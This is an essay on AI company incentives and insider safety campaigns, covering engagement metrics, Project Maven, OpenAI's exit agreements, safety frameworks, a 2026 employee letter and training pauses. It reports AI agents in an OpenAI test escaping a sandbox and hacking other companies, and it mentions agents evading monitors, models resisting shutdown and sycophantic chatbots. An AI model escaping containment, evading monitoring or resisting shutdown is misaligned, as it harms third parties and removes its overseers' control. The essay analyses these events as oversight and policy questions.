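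Even the harm that campaigners describe is uncertain. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which found that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots but did not find that these bonds amount to true attachment or addiction. Making a chatbot less affectionate can also hurt the people who rely on it. Some users grieve when a companion's personality changes, according to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026). Some ChatGPT users said the switch to GPT-5 felt like losing a friend.

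### Return visits as a goal

When OpenAI introduced break reminders, it wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that its aim "isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well". It said it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came to do. This is close to the measure of success Harris had wanted. But OpenAI also said it tracked whether people came back each day, week or month, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Return visits are a form of engagement, and in April they had been higher for the flattering model.

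In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let people choose a friendlier personality. But it did not restore the model it had withdrawn, and it had promised to block future releases over problems like sycophancy, a safeguard for adults as well as children. So the company had changed how it checked its product, but it still wanted people to come back more often.

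The cost of running a chatbot explains why return visits matter more to OpenAI than long sessions. An extra minute of scrolling costs Facebook almost nothing, whereas every chatbot reply uses computing power. If a subscriber pays $10 a month and an hour of chat costs the company 20 cents, the company keeps $4 when the subscriber chats for an hour a day and loses $2 when they chat for two. The company can therefore suggest a break without losing money, provided that the user comes back tomorrow and keeps paying. Advertising would give it more reason to prolong the conversation.

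Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that legal costs contributed, but that the company said its business would have been unsustainable even without them. The lawsuits probably hastened the company's failure, but they were not the only cause.

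In December, Smirks and Pangs won Character.AI at auction with a bid of over $32 million. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. A court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. Forty-two attorneys general had objected to selling children's conversations, and *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that no under-18 accounts or their data will go to the buyer. The buyer has promised to maintain Character.AI's safety standards, but the announcement doesn't mention the ban on open-ended chat for minors. The company adopted that ban voluntarily, and SB 243 would not by itself stop a new owner from dropping it.

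Companies are also building assistants that carry out tasks for their users. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT could book a doctor's appointment for someone who wasn't in the app. The Center for Humane Technology expects the next generation of these agents to be proactive and to have larger and more complex psychological effects than today's chatbots. An agent that books an appointment may save its user half an hour on the phone, but one that starts conversations could interrupt people as often as the notifications Harris complained about in 2013. A reminder to take a break after a long session would not reduce those interruptions.

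## Insider campaigns at the companies building advanced AI

Employees of AI companies have also campaigned over military work, contracts that kept former colleagues quiet, and how fast the technology is advancing. They had two advantages that Harris lacked at Google. Their skills were in short supply, and several of their chief executives had said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe.

### Google's weapons pledge

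In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software, and most of its staff learned of this from colleagues and the press in early 2018. About 4,000 employees eventually signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise never to build "warfare technology", and around a dozen resigned.

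The letter became public in April. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out weapons, along with surveillance that violates international norms. He said Google would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity.

The evidence that employees caused a change is clearer here than in any of the social media cases. Google's employees asked for two specific things and largely got both within about two months. Gizmodo reported that the head of the cloud business blamed the backlash when she announced the decision. The cost to Google was modest. According to emails leaked to The Intercept, the company had expected Maven to bring in up to $250 million a year, less than 0.2% of its 2018 revenue.

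The protest had much less effect on the military. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir, which later turned it into a large business. Employees who didn't want to work on weapons got what they asked for, but the protest didn't keep the technology out of drone warfare.

In February 2025, six years and eight months after making the pledge, Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue. Two executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, said that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. By then, staff had less power to object. Google had fired dozens of employees in 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

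In early 2026, Google and OpenAI employees tried to stop the Pentagon from turning to another supplier for what Anthropic would not provide. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* describes a joint letter asking Google and OpenAI to refuse as well. The signers thought the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, and wrote that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI then reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it kept both limits, but critics doubted that the wording was strong enough.

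### Leaving OpenAI without keeping quiet

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would handle advanced AI responsibly, refused, though he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

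Within a week, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released most former employees from the promise. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take shares back. As with Haugen's disclosures and Instagram Kids, the timing leaves little doubt about the cause. The change cost OpenAI almost no money and hardly slowed its work, but it made later criticism possible.

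The criticism came quickly. On 4 June, 13 people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* describes all of them as former OpenAI employees, but four still worked there and two came from Google DeepMind. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies for four things:

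- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- a culture in which staff can raise such concerns openly
- no retaliation against people who go public after other channels have failed

Companies were slow to respond. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. The institute noted that OpenAI published it only after the press exposed the company's exit agreements.

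California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made part of the request compulsory. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. The law counts a danger as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and tell the person who made a report what is being done about it.

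The law is narrower than what the letter proposed. It covers only employees whose job includes managing these risks. An engineer who works on making models faster and overhears that a colleague skipped a safety test may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected lawbreaking. The AI law also doesn't protect warnings to journalists, which is how the exit agreements became public.

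Insiders can fairly claim some of the credit. More than 100 employees of AI companies had backed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. But an expert group that Newsom then convened also recommended protecting whistleblowers, and the same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote both bills.

### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

Most of AI companies' safety promises are still voluntary. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises, which the first companies made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the files of numbers a thief would need to run a copy of a model. Their average score on that promise was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

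The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, so the scores show that the public can't check most of the promises. They don't measure how easy it is to steal a model, because a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would get a zero.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that state which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. By late 2025, 12 companies had one. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

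Such a grade measures what a company has written down. A vague framework can sit alongside careful work, and a company can rewrite a precise one when it becomes inconvenient. The revisions up to early 2026 went in both directions:

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Says it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards |
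| May 2025 | Anthropic | Applies stricter safeguards to a new model because it can't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds risks from models that manipulate people or resist being shut down |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its promise to stop training if its safeguards fall behind |

Anthropic's reversal matters most, because former OpenAI employees founded the company to show that caution was commercially possible, and in 2023 it published the first of these frameworks. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors were "blazing ahead". Harris had used the same argument in 2013 to explain why a single company won't stop competing for attention. Anthropic replaced the promise with a commitment to publish regular reports on the risks of its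 models.

### A letter that the executives signed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity task escaped from a locked environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman paused the training of OpenAI's models and said the pace of development might have to slow so that society could adapt.

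A week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

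*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints the letter and counts its signatures by company. By the first evening, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement within about a day.

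Unlike the Maven letter, which demanded that an employer give something up, "Pacing the Frontier" asked nothing of the signers' employers, so the companies' support is weak evidence that staff had changed their employers' minds. The organisers deliberately kept the request modest. Mowshowitz thinks they went as far as they could without losing important signatures, and that the breadth of support was itself news.

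Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about advanced AI for decades, thought they had conceded too much to get those signatures. He objected that people who believe AI might destroy civilisation had written only that a better future was "not guaranteed". He wrote that if engineers disagreed that badly about a bridge, someone would close it at once.

Other critics suspected the signers of advertising their products or seeking rules that would shut out competitors. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) replied that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that every signer he knew was sincere. That seems plausible for most of them, but a company can also benefit from rules it sincerely wants for everyone, as Meta could when it urged its rivals to accept its limits for teenagers.

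### The White House Accord

Two months later, on 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The agreement covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

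Each company has until the end of December to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. There is no penalty for missing the deadline, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

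The employees' statement may have helped persuade the companies to negotiate, but so may the Hugging Face breach. The Accord doesn't deliver what the employees asked for. They wanted tools for slowing AI development across companies and countries, whereas an auditor checks one company at a time. The auditors could still be useful if they can see what staff see and publish what they find. Meta's auditor at least works under a court order.

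### What six weeks bought

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legal requirements including risk assessments, outside testing and a limit on using AI to build its successors. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

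Outsiders can't confirm much of this. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably lead someone inside to blow the whistle. That is a reasonable answer in a company where a tenth of the staff signed the July statement. The possibility that insiders would speak up also makes the company's promise more credible, even if they say nothing.

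The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, modelled how much time such steps would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median estimates:

| Step | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to improve its successors | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
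| The same wait, but 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

In the model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's research continues. A run that begins in January can use whatever the researchers learned in November and December, so it starts late but from a better position. A waiting period applies again with every new model. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment, and Amodei wants governments to require the 60 to 90 days.

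All these numbers are uncertain because they depend on a forecast of how quickly AI will speed up its own development, and the estimates for waiting periods assume that companies keep to them throughout. Lifland also wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. But the gap between six weeks and three days is too wide for his preferences to explain, and it is a reason not to judge a pause by its calendar length.

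Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was measuring what Anthropic gave up commercially, while Lifland was measuring the time gained for everyone else. Anthropic may have given up a good part of its lead without delaying dangerous AI by even a week. The company also had aims other than gaining time. If the delay stops someone from stealing the weights, it will have been worth far more than three days, but so far nobody outside the company has reported whether security or alignment improved.

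Amodei's essay came out less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, as Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. New shareholders make it harder for the company to be cautious when caution puts it at a competitive disadvantage, which counts in Amodei's favour, but they also give the company a reason to look responsible.

### A limit on intelligence

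On the day Amodei published his essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all leading AI companies accept limits on how far AI may surpass people. The companies would raise these limits only after showing adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents such limits as a condition for continuing to build smarter AI. The company said it had paused work on its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after another agent escaped from a test.

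Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal did not include a number, anyone to check it or a penalty. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Unlike most calls for a slowdown, the proposal did suggest a unit of measurement.

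The unit is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the word that comes next a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is eight, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model might give that word a probability of one in four, and so have a perplexity of four. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

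Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but he thought a limit on loss would have serious drawbacks. Loss covers only pretraining and leaves out the reinforcement learning that later teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. Companies could game the limit, and it would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning. For example, a company might stop pretraining just short of the limit and use the computing power it saved to make the model better at hacking.

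Facebook had a similar problem in 2018. Its points for "meaningful" interactions began as a measure of what people valued, but staff, publishers and political parties learned how to generate them. A limit on AI would give companies even stronger reasons to evade it, so it would need several measures, taken by somebody independent.

The exchange of figures may turn out to matter more than the proposal. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing OpenAI's numbers would give competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Kokotajlo, a former insider, thanked him and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Within days Anthropic published its own numbers, which it had kept secret. OpenAI's disclosure prompted this, and Kokotajlo's remark may have helped.

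### Why AI insiders may do better

Amodei calls this effect the "Race to the Top". His clearest example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He doesn't name a practice or a company, and he has reason to think well of his own strategy. But his account is plausible, because the industry competes fiercely for a few thousand researchers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's.

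Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but notes that candidates may praise a practice because they want the job. His larger objection is that a company must be near the frontier to influence others, and getting there makes them race faster. Amodei concedes that these two effects are in tension, and nobody has measured which is larger.

Employees who are hard to replace can change what an AI company does when enough of them agree, but they don't necessarily want it to be more cautious. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees were opposing a board whose job was to put the company's mission ahead of its profits, and many of them were about to sell shares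 in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

A small group may achieve something even without that leverage. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood Research, argues in *Ten people on the inside* (2025) that people should prepare for a company that mostly ignores the danger but employs about ten people who take it seriously. Those ten could get their managers to accept only measures that require little from the company, such as software that monitors AI agents. George Volichenko's team at Instagram was in much the same position, and its measure reached almost nobody because teenagers had to switch it on. Ten people inside an AI company could avoid that problem by installing a monitor on every agent, although a capable agent might learn to evade it.

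AI insiders have also spoken up earlier in their industry's development than Harris did. He began when phones and feeds already earned their makers billions, and he asked those companies to do less of what made them money. Many AI safeguards, by contrast, also protect the company. Anthropic doesn't want anyone to steal its models, and OpenAI gained nothing from hacking Hugging Face. On those points, an advocate only has to persuade executives to do more of what they already want, at least until doing so would make them fall behind competitors.

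### Why they may do worse

Competition among AI companies is at least as strong as it was among social media companies. Axios describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might prefer a slower race but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". He was slightly too pessimistic, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the following months, but the pauses lasted only weeks and neither company gave up the race.

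The AI Futures Project doubts that companies can do much better than this. It thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. It therefore wants to halt AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland expects governments to make serious mistakes when deciding which models to block, but thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because it could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first and would delay the technology's benefits.

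Kokotajlo and his colleagues have given up on voluntary restraint but still try to influence companies. They praised the waiting period, calculated its effect and suggested a longer one. After leaving Google, Harris similarly began asking senators for rules while still telling companies how to design a feed.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than it was in social media. Arturo Béjar could test Instagram's promises by creating an account for an invented teenager, but outsiders can't open an account on a model that is still in training. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can’t see what’s going on inside AI labs". It has begun to let outside evaluators work within the company, with access close to an employee's. They could become something like permanent whistleblowers who don't depend on the company for a career, although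 for now Anthropic can end their access.

Employees' leverage may not last either. The July signers were worried that AI would soon do most AI research. If they are right, researchers will become easier to replace, and companies will have little reason to fear resignations. An insider campaign that depends on scarce staff must win concessions before then and get them written into laws or contracts that outlast the shortage.

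Courts finally forced large changes at Meta, and AI cases are now reaching them. According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach, which the state says was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. Internal warnings could matter as much in that case as they did against Meta. The breach did limited damage and left victims who could describe it, which makes it the kind of early accident that courts and lawmakers can learn from.

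The outcome that worries AI insiders most may come without such a warning. Teenagers used Instagram for more than a decade before a court limited their hours on it, and the states could build their case from the harm that had built up by then. Jason Wolfe, another OpenAI signer, wrote in July that many experts thought an explosion in AI's abilities was plausible within two years, which is less time than Meta and the states spent negotiating their settlement.
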